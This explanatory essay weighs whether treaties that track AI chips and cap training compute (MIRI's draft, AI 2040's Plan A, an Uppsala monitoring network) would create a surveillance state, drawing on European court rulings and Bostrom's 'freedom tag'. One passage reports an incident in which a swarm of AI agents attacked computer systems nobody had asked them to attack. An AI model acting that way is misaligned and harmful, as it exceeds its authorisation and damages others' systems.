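# Would an international treaty that monitors frontier AI training amount to a global surveillance state?

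## Training runs, treaties and the surveillance charge

Several research groups, and more recently the heads of some AI companies, have proposed that states agree to limit or slow the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence. Under the detailed proposals, states would mainly monitor hardware. They would track the specialised chips that AI needs, inspect the buildings that house them, and check that nobody runs a larger computation than the agreement allows. Critics say this would require a global surveillance state or grow into one, while defenders say it means inspecting a small number of very large industrial sites. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, so both sides are arguing about drafts and scenarios.

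### What a training run is

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. The developer starts with random weights and feeds in an enormous amount of text or other data. Computers measure the error in the model's predictions, adjust every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeat these steps a great many times. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, such as a question typed into a chatbot, and it doesn't change the weights.

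Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. For language models a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An AI chip is a processor built for this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a real training run. At that speed one H100 would need some 475 years for the job, and ten thousand of them working together would need two and a half weeks.

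Answering a single query takes far less computation than training. Inference requires roughly 2 × N operations per token, so a thousand-token answer from the same model takes about half a second of one chip's capacity. But with hundreds of millions of users, inference also fills data centres, and it runs on the same kinds of chips as training. An inspector therefore can't tell whether anyone is training a model in a data centre just from finding it busy.

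A compute threshold is a size, in FLOP or in chips, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act already uses one. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a little above the run in the example. A sufficiently high threshold appeals to people drafting a treaty because it leaves out almost everybody, including university laboratories and small firms, which fall far below it.

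Runs that cross it are hard to hide, at least for now. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the usual account. Only a few companies design AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them, such as those run by TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China. Most of the chips go into data centres the size of small towns or cities, which use as much electricity as entire power plants produce. Sales records should help locate many of the rest. The forecasters behind the plan estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way, but they are advocates of the plan and nobody has tested their estimate.

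The price of AI chips further limits who could carry out a large training run. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander puts an H100 at $40,000, so the ten thousand chips in the example would cost $400 million, not including buildings or power lines. Ordinary computers are a poor substitute because slow connections and small memories waste most of their combined capacity. Alexander says the largest successful training run spread across multiple sites reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips.

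The proposals start with chips mainly because chips are the input to a frontier model that satellites can detect and inspectors can count. Algorithms are easy to copy, and researchers can work anywhere.

### Why anyone wants a limit, and why it needs checking

People who want a limit mainly fear that AI will advance faster than its makers' ability to control it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could do catastrophic harm. Others go further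 and fear human extinction. Many informed people share none of these fears, and they have little reason to accept even a mild treaty.

A developer that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might prefer that all slow down, yet each does better by carrying on whatever the others do. Governments face the same problem, with military power at stake as well as revenue. If the United States held back and China secretly did not, the United States would be worse off than if it had never signed a treaty, and China faces the same risk from the United States.

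So neither side will take the other's word. They need what Alexander calls a "trustless" agreement, one that a government could safely sign while assuming that the other side will cheat if it can. Friendly states might accept each other's declarations, but rivals need to check the declared data centres themselves and see enough to rule out hidden ones. A cap on training could be written in a single line. Nearly all the intrusion comes from the checks that distrust makes necessary, and these checks give rise to the surveillance charge.

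### How the charge arose

The surveillance charge is about as old as the proposals. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Opponents soon objected that nobody could enforce a lasting pause without watching every computer on earth. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, answered in 2023 with a heading to the effect that no one was proposing a global surveillance state. At that stage, neither side had much of a scheme to point to. Looking back from 2026, Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from models that weak.

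By 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used in training runs, measured in FLOP, track AI chips and verify how they are used. It would also prohibit some kinds of AI research and require the parties to check that nobody was doing it. Those checks matter for the surveillance question because research happens in people's heads and conversations as well as in data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that their scheme creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

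The argument reached a much larger audience in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo and known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The new scenario is a recommendation told as a story in which Washington and Beijing agree to track the world's AI chips, move them into data centres that both can audit, and hold off superintelligence until 2040. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, reported that one of the most common objections was that such chip controls amounted to an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one unseen guard could watch every inmate. He replied, in brief, that governments regulate medicines and banks in much the same way.

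Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made the more careful version of the complaint, which Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reproduces. Naam concluded that the plan's restrictions violated at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He granted that the planners meant to prevent authoritarianism but still called the result "a recipe for authoritarianism". Mowshowitz, who does not endorse the plan as written, thought the comparison with twentieth-century dictatorships was exaggerated, but he accepted that the plan raises "obvious dangers from centralization and expansion of government power".

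Mowshowitz also noticed that the people who see dystopia in chip controls are mostly those who don't expect superintelligence soon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, said his own view depends on the same question. He would side with the critics if he were sure that AI would remain an ordinary technology, and lean towards the planners if he were sure that superintelligence was coming by 2030, but he is sure of neither. Much of the disagreement over surveillance is therefore about what the surveillance would achieve. The charge still matters, since a monitoring system could be oppressive even if the danger were real.

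### From the September slowdown to December 2026

As bloggers argued about Plan A, support for slowing AI development grew among AI companies and their employees. In June 2026 Anthropic had proposed that leading developers work out how to pause together (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At the end of July, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described a joint statement by employees asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

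Amodei's most definite commitment on verification is to have each frontier developer admit a team of outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He calls this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting such a team. In his outline for agreements with authoritarian governments, he writes of "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance" and makes cooperation conditional on verification being possible at all.

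How hard that would be depends on what the governments agree to. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, set out Amodei's ladder of possible agreements, from the easiest to the hardest:

- a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
- tests of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body;
- a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself;
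- a substantial slowing of AI development as a whole, or even a pause.

Counting chips would do little to enforce a ban on dangerous uses, which concerns what people do with finished models. It would help far more in enforcing an overall slowdown. For a speed limit on self-improvement, it would help somewhat, but inspectors would also have to know what the chips in a developer's own research programme were doing. A treaty that looks politically modest may therefore need monitoring of how chips are used, which is more intrusive than counting them.

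The idea met suspicion in both countries. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between states was "highly unrealistic". In China, the state-run Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) attributed the American executives' appeal to a wish to keep their hold on the market. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts expected no slowdown agreement when the two presidents met later that month. The meeting ended without an agreement to slow down.

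The United States and China have a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. In August, IFP, an American think tank, recommended that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures, which suggests that the work is at an early stage. After a further meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Within the United States, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, in September. Neither the accord nor the talks with China creates an international inspectorate or a limit on training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei himself calls an outright pause infeasible and undesirable.

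### Three questions inside one charge

"It would be a surveillance state" can mean at least three things, and a good answer to one may not address the others.

Under present plans, a treaty would at first mostly monitor companies: chip factories, their customers and data centre operators. Monitoring these companies would also mean monitoring people who work for them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a defence of the idea from August 2026, describes inspectors who question employees and direct AI agents to read through large amounts of company data. An engineer at a frontier developer would be under close scrutiny. Someone who only uses a chatbot need not be observed at all, provided that the inspectors can check training without opening users' conversations.

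A treaty might have to monitor more over time, because training gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Alexander concedes that a model which takes a city-sized data centre today may one day need only academic-grade hardware, and that stopping this trend entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". He proposes using the agreement while it lasts and finishing within a few decades. Some readers of the AI Futures Project announcement instead wanted legal limits on publishing and teaching AI research, which would extend enforcement from machines to speech.

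A government could misuse the equipment that enforces a treaty, even if the drafters never intended it. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in any registered data centre. A government might use that power to hold its rival to an agreement, or use the same equipment to shut down a company that had displeased it.

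## What surveillance and a surveillance state are

Defenders and critics of the treaty often disagree about what "surveillance" means. The word can mean watching people or, more broadly, systematically watching anything, including machines. Counting chips is surveillance only in the broader sense, so a defender who denies that it is surveillance and a critic who insists that it is can both be right.

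### Watching people and watching things

English took the word "surveillance" from French in the nineteenth century, and for a long time it mostly meant a close watch on a suspected spy or criminal. Sociologists now use it much more broadly. In a common definition, David Lyon, a sociologist at Queen's University in Canada, describes surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" in order to influence, manage, protect or direct people (*Surveillance*, 2022).

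Under this definition, an employer who logs when each worker arrives is carrying out surveillance, and so is a hospital that keeps checking on its patients. A neighbour who happens to glance through a window is not, because the glance is neither systematic nor routine. Lyon includes protection among the purposes because people can reasonably want someone to watch over them, for instance to guard against disease or crime. A shorter definition, in a paper he wrote for the Royal Society of Canada, lists only control, influence and management, which is closer to what critics of governments usually have in mind. Under the longer definition, at least, a practice can be surveillance without being objectionable.

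In the wide sense, surveillance need not involve personal details. Epidemiologists speak of disease surveillance when a laboratory tests a city's sewage for a virus, although it learns nobody's name. Lyon himself notes that the objects of surveillance can include birds and viruses. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, officially calls its seals and cameras "containment and surveillance". Neither the sewage test nor a seal on a fuel store is surveillance in the narrow sense.

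A programme can shift from one sense of surveillance to the other. Disease surveillance becomes surveillance of people once doctors have to report each tuberculosis patient by name. Similarly, an inspector who counts AI chips is monitoring equipment, but she starts monitoring people too if she asks for a list of the staff who entered the data hall.

Lyon also distinguishes surveillance from spying and monitoring. Spying involves secrecy and implies an enemy or a competitor. Monitoring is regular checking and reporting, and in a workplace it can be the same activity as surveillance. People who say "surveillance" tend to be interested in power and resistance to it, while those who say "monitoring" tend to be interested in whether the checks work. The two sides of the AI debate fail to address each other's concerns for roughly this reason.

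### What the panopticon adds

Some critics of Plan A invoked Bentham's panopticon, a prison whose cells form a ring around a central tower. Light from an outer window makes each prisoner visible from the tower, and blinds hide the guard. Since a prisoner can never tell whether the guard is looking, he has to behave as if the guard always is, even if the tower is sometimes empty.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault turned the design into a theory of modern society in 1975. He argued that people who might be under observation at any moment begin to discipline themselves, in schools and factories as well as in prisons. Lyon points out that Foucault describes a different technique earlier in the same chapter of his book. When plague struck a town in the seventeenth century, officials collected details about the victims, sorted people into categories and treated each category differently.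 Present-day surveillance derives at least as much from those plague records as from the tower. In much of it, computers compile profiles from purchases, phone signals and web searches, often without any person looking at the time.

Bentham's principle is not especially sinister in itself. Tax authorities rely on it when they audit a small share of returns without telling people in advance whose they will choose. Nuclear inspectors do too, since a plant operator doesn't know which hours of video they will study closely. Whether the result is oppressive depends largely on who is being watched. A company that has to assume an inspector may be looking at its machines is in a very different position from a citizen who has to assume someone may be listening to her conversations.

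### Where European courts draw the line

Mass surveillance is the collection of information about people in general, without prior suspicion of any of them. *Surveillance Culture* (Lyon, 2017) uses the phrase "suspicionless surveillance" for the US National Security Agency practices that Edward Snowden exposed. European judges have ruled on how much mass surveillance a democracy may conduct. Their rulings explain what makes a monitoring system better or worse, though they don't bind the United States or China, the two states that any AI treaty would need most.

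In 2006 the European Union adopted a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for six months to two years so that police could consult them. The records covered who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they said. A campaign group challenged the directive in Ireland, and a provincial government and more than 11,000 individuals challenged it in Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union declared the directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014).

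The judges accepted that the records would help police fight serious crime, but they objected to the breadth of the collection, which affected "practically the entire European population", including people without even a remote link to a crime. The directive didn't confine collection to a period, a district or a group of likely suspects, and it made no exception for communications covered by professional secrecy. Call records, taken together, show where a person lives, where she goes and whom she sees, so leaving out the content of communications didn't make the directive lawful. The court did find that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact, because nobody could read the communications themselves.

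The directive's controls on access were also weak. It did not require a court or independent body to approve police requests, and it did not keep the number of officials with access to a minimum. It also did not ensure that companies irreversibly destroyed the data at the end of the retention period.

Seven years later judges in Strasbourg considered a more intrusive practice. The European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerns bulk interception, in which an intelligence agency takes communications directly from the cables that carry them. Ní Loideáin (2021), in *Bulk Surveillance*, notes that this may affect millions of people and can include the text of their emails. The court divided the process into four stages:

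1. The agency intercepts the traffic and stores it for a while.
2. Computers search it with "selectors", such as a particular email address.
3. An analyst examines whatever the search has picked out.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them and perhaps shares them with other countries.

The intrusion grows with each stage. The court regards the interference as fairly slight if the agency intercepts a message and immediately discards it. Storing personal data is an interference even if nobody has read it, and safeguards are most needed when an analyst examines the content or studies a particular person. The judges weren't persuaded that data about communications are necessarily less revealing than the communications themselves, and they applied the same safeguards to both.

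The court held that states may use bulk interception against serious threats to national security if the system has what it called "end-to-end safeguards". Officials must assess at every stage whether the measure is necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset, an independent authority must supervise it, and an independent body must review it afterwards. National law must also set out, among other things, the grounds for interception, the limits on storage and the precautions for sharing material. The court's summary of the judgment, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), lists three defects in the British system. A minister approved the warrants. The applications didn't state what categories of search terms the agency would use. Analysts could search for an identifiable person's email address without prior approval from anyone else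 in the agency.

Two further requirements would matter to an international inspectorate. First, anyone who suspects that an agency has intercepted her messages must have an effective remedy. The state need not notify her, but if it doesn't, she must be able to go to an independent body with the power to order the agency to stop and to destroy the material it holds. Second, a state that passes intercepted material abroad must make sure that the recipient stores it securely and restricts its further disclosure.

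One court struck down a scheme that excluded content, while the other was prepared to allow one that included it, partly because the schemes had different purposes. The directive served ordinary criminal investigation, whereas the British system was mainly for foreign intelligence and security threats, where Strasbourg gives governments more discretion. Together, the judgments support the view that a government has to show more about its purpose and safeguards as collection widens, but not the view that all collection without suspicion is unlawful.

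The law is still changing. In September 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union before it rules, gave his opinion on a Belgian law about communications records. According to the court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he thinks states could require general retention under strict conditions. Providers would have to keep the categories of data in "watertight" separation, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's life. The Belgian law lacks that separation, and he advised the court to reject several of the law's rules.

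In *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, Berthélémy and Lund (2026), critics from two digital-rights groups, also point out that some of the Belgian law's retention is supposedly limited to particular geographical areas, but the government's criteria cover almost the entire country. A threshold in an AI treaty could similarly look narrow but apply broadly, so it matters how many people and machines a rule covers in practice.

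### The complete case

A surveillance state routinely watches its population and uses what it learns to control people. East Germany did both. Its secret police kept files on millions of citizens and used them to break up opposition. A country with cameras on every street but independent courts and free elections also watches its population routinely, but people can disagree about whether it uses what it learns to control them.

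The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a global surveillance state in detail in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what humanity would have to do if somebody discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction. His main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could build from glass, metal and a battery. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and didn't fear punishment, the police would have to stop every attempt in advance.

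In Bostrom's hypothetical "high-tech panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag carries cameras and microphones pointing in all directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own.

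Bostrom calculates that the scheme would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Every state would have to take part if a single attack could kill billions of people, and Bostrom compares a state that refused on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

Bostrom says he chose the tag's Orwellian name deliberately, and that the paper offers no judgment on the overall balance of arguments. He treats the existence of such a technology as an open question. He also warns that a surveillance system could protect despots from rebellion, and that even building one and leaving it switched off would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". News coverage has sometimes oversimplified his position by presenting the tag as his recommendation. Futurism, a technology news site, wrote that he suggests "we lean into mass government surveillance".

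He does think the possibility of such a technology is a neglected reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance. He suggests that it might be too late to start building the system once the danger is visible, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. The fairest reading is that he makes a conditional argument and leaves open whether the condition holds.

The condition also limits what the paper implies about other technologies. Bostrom's scenario requires watching everybody because nobody can track all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Where a dangerous activity depends on scarce equipment or a few suppliers, he recommends narrower measures first. For biotechnology, he suggests having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

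### Seven tests

The definitions, the judgments and Bostrom's scenario suggest seven questions to ask of any system of observation.

1. Does it observe people or equipment? Lyon's definition depends on personal details. Readings from a machine can reveal those too, so the answer depends on what an observer could learn about somebody from the data, wherever the sensor points.
2. How many people does it cover? The Luxembourg judges gave great weight to the fact that the directive reached nearly everyone in Europe. The Belgian example is a reason to count the people affected in practice.
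3. Does anyone read content, such as what people say or write? Reading it is usually worse, although both courts found that records without content can expose a private life.
4. Does selection need a trigger, such as evidence of a crime? Bostrom mentions a partial scheme in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the tag. The device would be identical, but it would no longer watch the general population.
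5. How long does the operator keep the data, and for what use? Long storage leaves time for function creep, the use of a system for purposes other than its original one.
6. Who can see the data? It matters how many officials have access, whether somebody independent has to approve it, and whether foreign governments get copies.
7. What recourse do the observed have? In the Strasbourg judgment this means an independent body that can order an agency to stop and to delete.

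Adding up the answers does not settle whether a system is a surveillance state. The freedom tag has some respectable protections, such as blurring intimate body parts, allowing identities to be hidden until an investigation needs them, and closely monitoring the freedom officers. These would reduce abuse, but a system that films everyone all day and sends the police to stop forbidden acts is a surveillance state even with them. In less extreme cases, the answer can depend on the safeguards.

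### Four hard cases

A smart electricity meter measures the electricity that equipment uses and records nothing that anyone says or writes, but half-hourly readings can show when a household gets up and when it goes on holiday. A monthly total shows very little. A country that put the same meter in every home could therefore create either a billing system or a record of domestic life, depending on how often the meters send readings and whether the police can search them.

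Number-plate cameras photograph every passing car, whether or not the driver is suspected of anything, and compare the plate with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. How intrusive this is depends mostly on how long police keep the records. New Hampshire generally requires police to delete them within three minutes, so its system resembles the interception and immediate discarding that the European Court of Human Rights considered a slight interference. British police can keep the records for a year, which is long enough to reconstruct a driver's habits. The Court of Justice of the European Union had much the same objection to keeping phone records.

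A census does badly on the first four tests. It collects personal details from the whole population without needing to suspect anyone, and officials read the answers. Yet few people would call a country a surveillance state for holding one. The difference is in how the data is used. Statisticians publish totals, and the law normally forbids officials to use a person's answers against them. That protection failed during the Second World War, when the US Census Bureau supplied data that helped the army round up Japanese Americans. A census is acceptable largely because of its rules, so its safety depends on the government's willingness to keep them.

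The camera in a reactor hall is nearly the opposite of the number-plate camera. It looks worse on trigger and access, because it may run for years without any suspicion of wrongdoing and a foreign inspector can study the pictures. But it points at nuclear fuel and records only the few people who work there. The inspectors want to know whether anyone has moved the fuel, and have little use for a technician's identity. The camera is weakest on recourse, because although the plant's government can dispute an inspector's findings, a technician would struggle to bring a complaint against the agency, which has immunity from national courts.

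## What the proposed treaties would require

Under one proposal, states would notify each other of their largest training runs, which fits how defenders often describe a treaty, as limited to monitoring frontier training runs. MIRI's draft would go beyond that description by banning training at about a hundredth of frontier scale and putting clusters of as few as seventeen AI chips under inspection. Plan A would mostly monitor the companies that make, buy and house AI chips in bulk. A proposal from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre would add data from power grids and cloud services.

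### Notice of very large runs

The least intrusive design doesn't limit training. MIRI's *Summary* describes it as an early stage on the way to a full agreement. The United States and China would track AI hardware within their own borders and open secure channels between their AI and cybersecurity officials. They would periodically disclose what their most important AI systems can do and what hardware they have, and each would notify the other before a major training run. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1988 to notify each other of missile launches.

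MIRI doesn't say what counts as "major". If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, as in the European Union's AI Act, few developers would have anything to report. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed that threshold as of 2025, starting with GPT-4, and several came from the same companies. A notice could consist of the developer's name and the run's location, start date and expected size, with nothing about the people who later use the model.

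A government that fears a secret project can't tell from its rival's silence whether one exists. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends "trusted, visible, and confidential" ways to verify claims about frontier AI to reduce the risk of escalation. A notice alone gives the other side very little to verify. MIRI treats notices as a way to build confidence while the two countries negotiate limits they can check.

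### MIRI's two texts

MIRI has published its proposal in two versions. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 report by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Both have the same limits on training and the same sixteen-chip rule, but they give different people the power to enforce them.

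| | Website draft | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | Fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China, with room to add others |
| How the council decides | Mostly by majority | Unanimously |
| Inspectorate | International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition Technical Body |
| Permission for a medium-sized run | Thirty days' silence from the agency counts as approval, unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |

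The report's arrangement would give the United States and China a great deal of power over other countries. If France joined, a French laboratory would, on a plain reading, need permission from American and Chinese inspectors to train a medium-sized model. The unanimity requirement also seems to let either country block a short-notice inspection of its own sites. That may be why the arrangement also commits both countries to checking on each other with their own intelligence services.

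The details that follow come from the website draft, which presents its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

### The draft, article by article

Article I commits each party not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Article II defines the terms, some broadly. A "training run" includes any process that adjusts a model's weights, so it covers fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) as well as the original run. "Post-training" includes fine-tuning and similar later stages, as well as any further training of a model that existed when the treaty took effect, so developers couldn't avoid the rules by building on existing models.

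Article III sets up the agency and its council. Article IV then sorts training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without oversight or approval.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the government must report the run to the agency before it starts.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Post-training is illegal above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the general limit.

The rules for the middle band are closer to licensing than to reporting. A developer must hand over all of its training code and an estimate of the total computation, and give agency staff supervised access to all of its data. If the access is inadequate, the agency may refuse permission. It may also approve a set of small changes to the procedure in advance, ask for copies of the model during and after training, and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The agency must keep what it learns confidential unless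 it finds a violation. The council can make exceptions by a two-thirds vote for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The treaty's upper limit is far below today's frontier. A US export rule, discussed in *The AI Diffusion Framework* from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the frontier at 10²⁶ FLOP and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus at about 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Companies gave both models away, and the treaty would make it illegal to train either again. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and better algorithms keep raising what a run of any given size can achieve. With a limit this low, the treaty would monitor and prohibit a good deal of training that nobody would call frontier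 work today.

Article V requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that the government has declared to the agency. That limit is double the eight chips that the book had suggested as clearly safe. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection or work together on the same job. The draft's examples of clusters include three standard eight-chip servers in one building and "every supercomputer".

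Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and send the agency a register listing the chips' type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction. The facilities would also have to be few enough, and close enough to airports, for inspectors to cover them all.

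Article VI extends the tracking back to the factories. Inspectors would follow new AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared cluster, and a factory that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other but not to outsiders. The article also covers exports of ordinary chips made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, including the main processors in modern phones and laptops. Members could trade those freely among themselves but would need the agency's authorisation to sell them to anyone else.

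Under Article VII, the agency would continuously check what all the chips in declared clusters are doing. This would include chips that only answer users' requests, because otherwise an operator could train a model and call it inference. If the agency couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Articles VIII and IX restrict some kinds of AI research and extend the treaty's checks to researchers. Article X lets the agency inspect suspected sites when it has credible information, but no more than 20 times a year in any one country. The government concerned must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch it and search people and vehicles as they leave. Article X also protects whistleblowers and encourages them to come forward. Articles XI and XII cover disputes and enforcement, which ranges from sanctions to military attacks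 on AI hardware as a last resort.

### Plan A's registers

Plan A, being a story, has no articles to go through. Its authors give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a column from a Japanese consultancy that takes its figures from the scenario and its supplements. Astral Codex Ten lists what each part of the industry would have to do:

- Chip factories register with the government and admit inspectors.
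- Buyers, such as Google, also register and admit inspectors, and they need permission to resell.
- Data centres register, admit inspectors and prove that they are secure against cyberattack. Their chips would eventually have a mechanism for remote shutdown.
- Data centres that train models publish basic information, including the size of their runs, in a public database. They must also be able to prove that they are running the code they say they are.

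The scenario phases in these duties from 2029. First, the major owners of data centres and their suppliers publicly declare large purchases and sales of chips, starting with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $100 million by then, by the scenario's estimate. Within a year, the two governments have accounted for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.

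Governments can't trace about 1% of chip sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers or the owners had retired the chips. Satellite images reveal about half of the missing chips. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

During that first year, Plan A is stricter than MIRI's draft in one way, because it stops all new training. Companies can keep running their existing models, and each side fits devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training new ones. Training resumes openly in 2030, and almost all AI research becomes public, including the methods behind each new model. Inference is supposed to stay private, but a critic of the AI Futures Project objects that the plan would guarantee that privacy for only a small part of the world's AI use.

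Unlike MIRI's approach, Plan A would make research public. MIRI's agency would keep a developer's code confidential, whereas Plan A would let competitors and outside auditors read it and raise concerns. This would expose trade secrets but ease worries about abuse, since the governments running the system would not be the only ones able to see how companies train their models. The plan would also ban training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander considers this a real loss of freedom but not surveillance, because nobody would search private computers for the models people already have.

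### The Uppsala network

The broadest monitoring appears in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a short article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published in June 2026. It covers 99 methods of checking compliance in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two countries, the parties almost always inspected each other. Agreements among many countries were about ten times as likely to use inspectors from an international organisation, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national inspectors did.

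From this they conclude that a treaty among many countries needs its own organisation, with continuous monitoring as its main tool. A "Global AI Monitoring Network" would collect four kinds of information:

- data from power grids;
- data on exports of semiconductors;
- patterns in the use of cloud APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software sends requests to a cloud service;
- technical readings that operators volunteer.

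Inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities, and would visit other sites when a member state asked or the network detected an anomaly. Certain anomalies in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that governments seldom demand such inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally, and with an automatic trigger, no state would have to make the accusation.

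How intrusive the network would be depends on details that the proposal leaves for later work. Grid data could mean the electricity use of each large industrial site, which reveals almost nothing about individuals, or it could mean readings from every smart meter in a city. Cloud data could be a monthly total for each data centre or a log of which customer sent requests and when. Such a log would resemble the phone records in the *Digital Rights Ireland* case, which did not include what people said but still exposed their private lives. The proposal also has no compute threshold, so nothing in it yet confines the collection to companies that could train a frontier model, and "monitoring frontier training runs" is a poor description of it as it stands. It is only a sketch, though, and a careful version might use nothing more detailed than site totals.

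The campaign group ControlAI also leaves open how far monitoring would extend. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour want countries to prohibit superintelligence and to regulate and monitor its "precursors", which include computing power and the AI systems now in use. The obligations would begin only when enough countries had joined. One penalty they suggest is sanctions against countries that automate too much of their economy. Applying it would require measuring how much of a country's work AI is doing, which has little to do with training runs.

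### What a given number of chips can train

MIRI's thresholds are easier to judge as lengths of time. One H100-equivalent can perform 990 trillion operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that:

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

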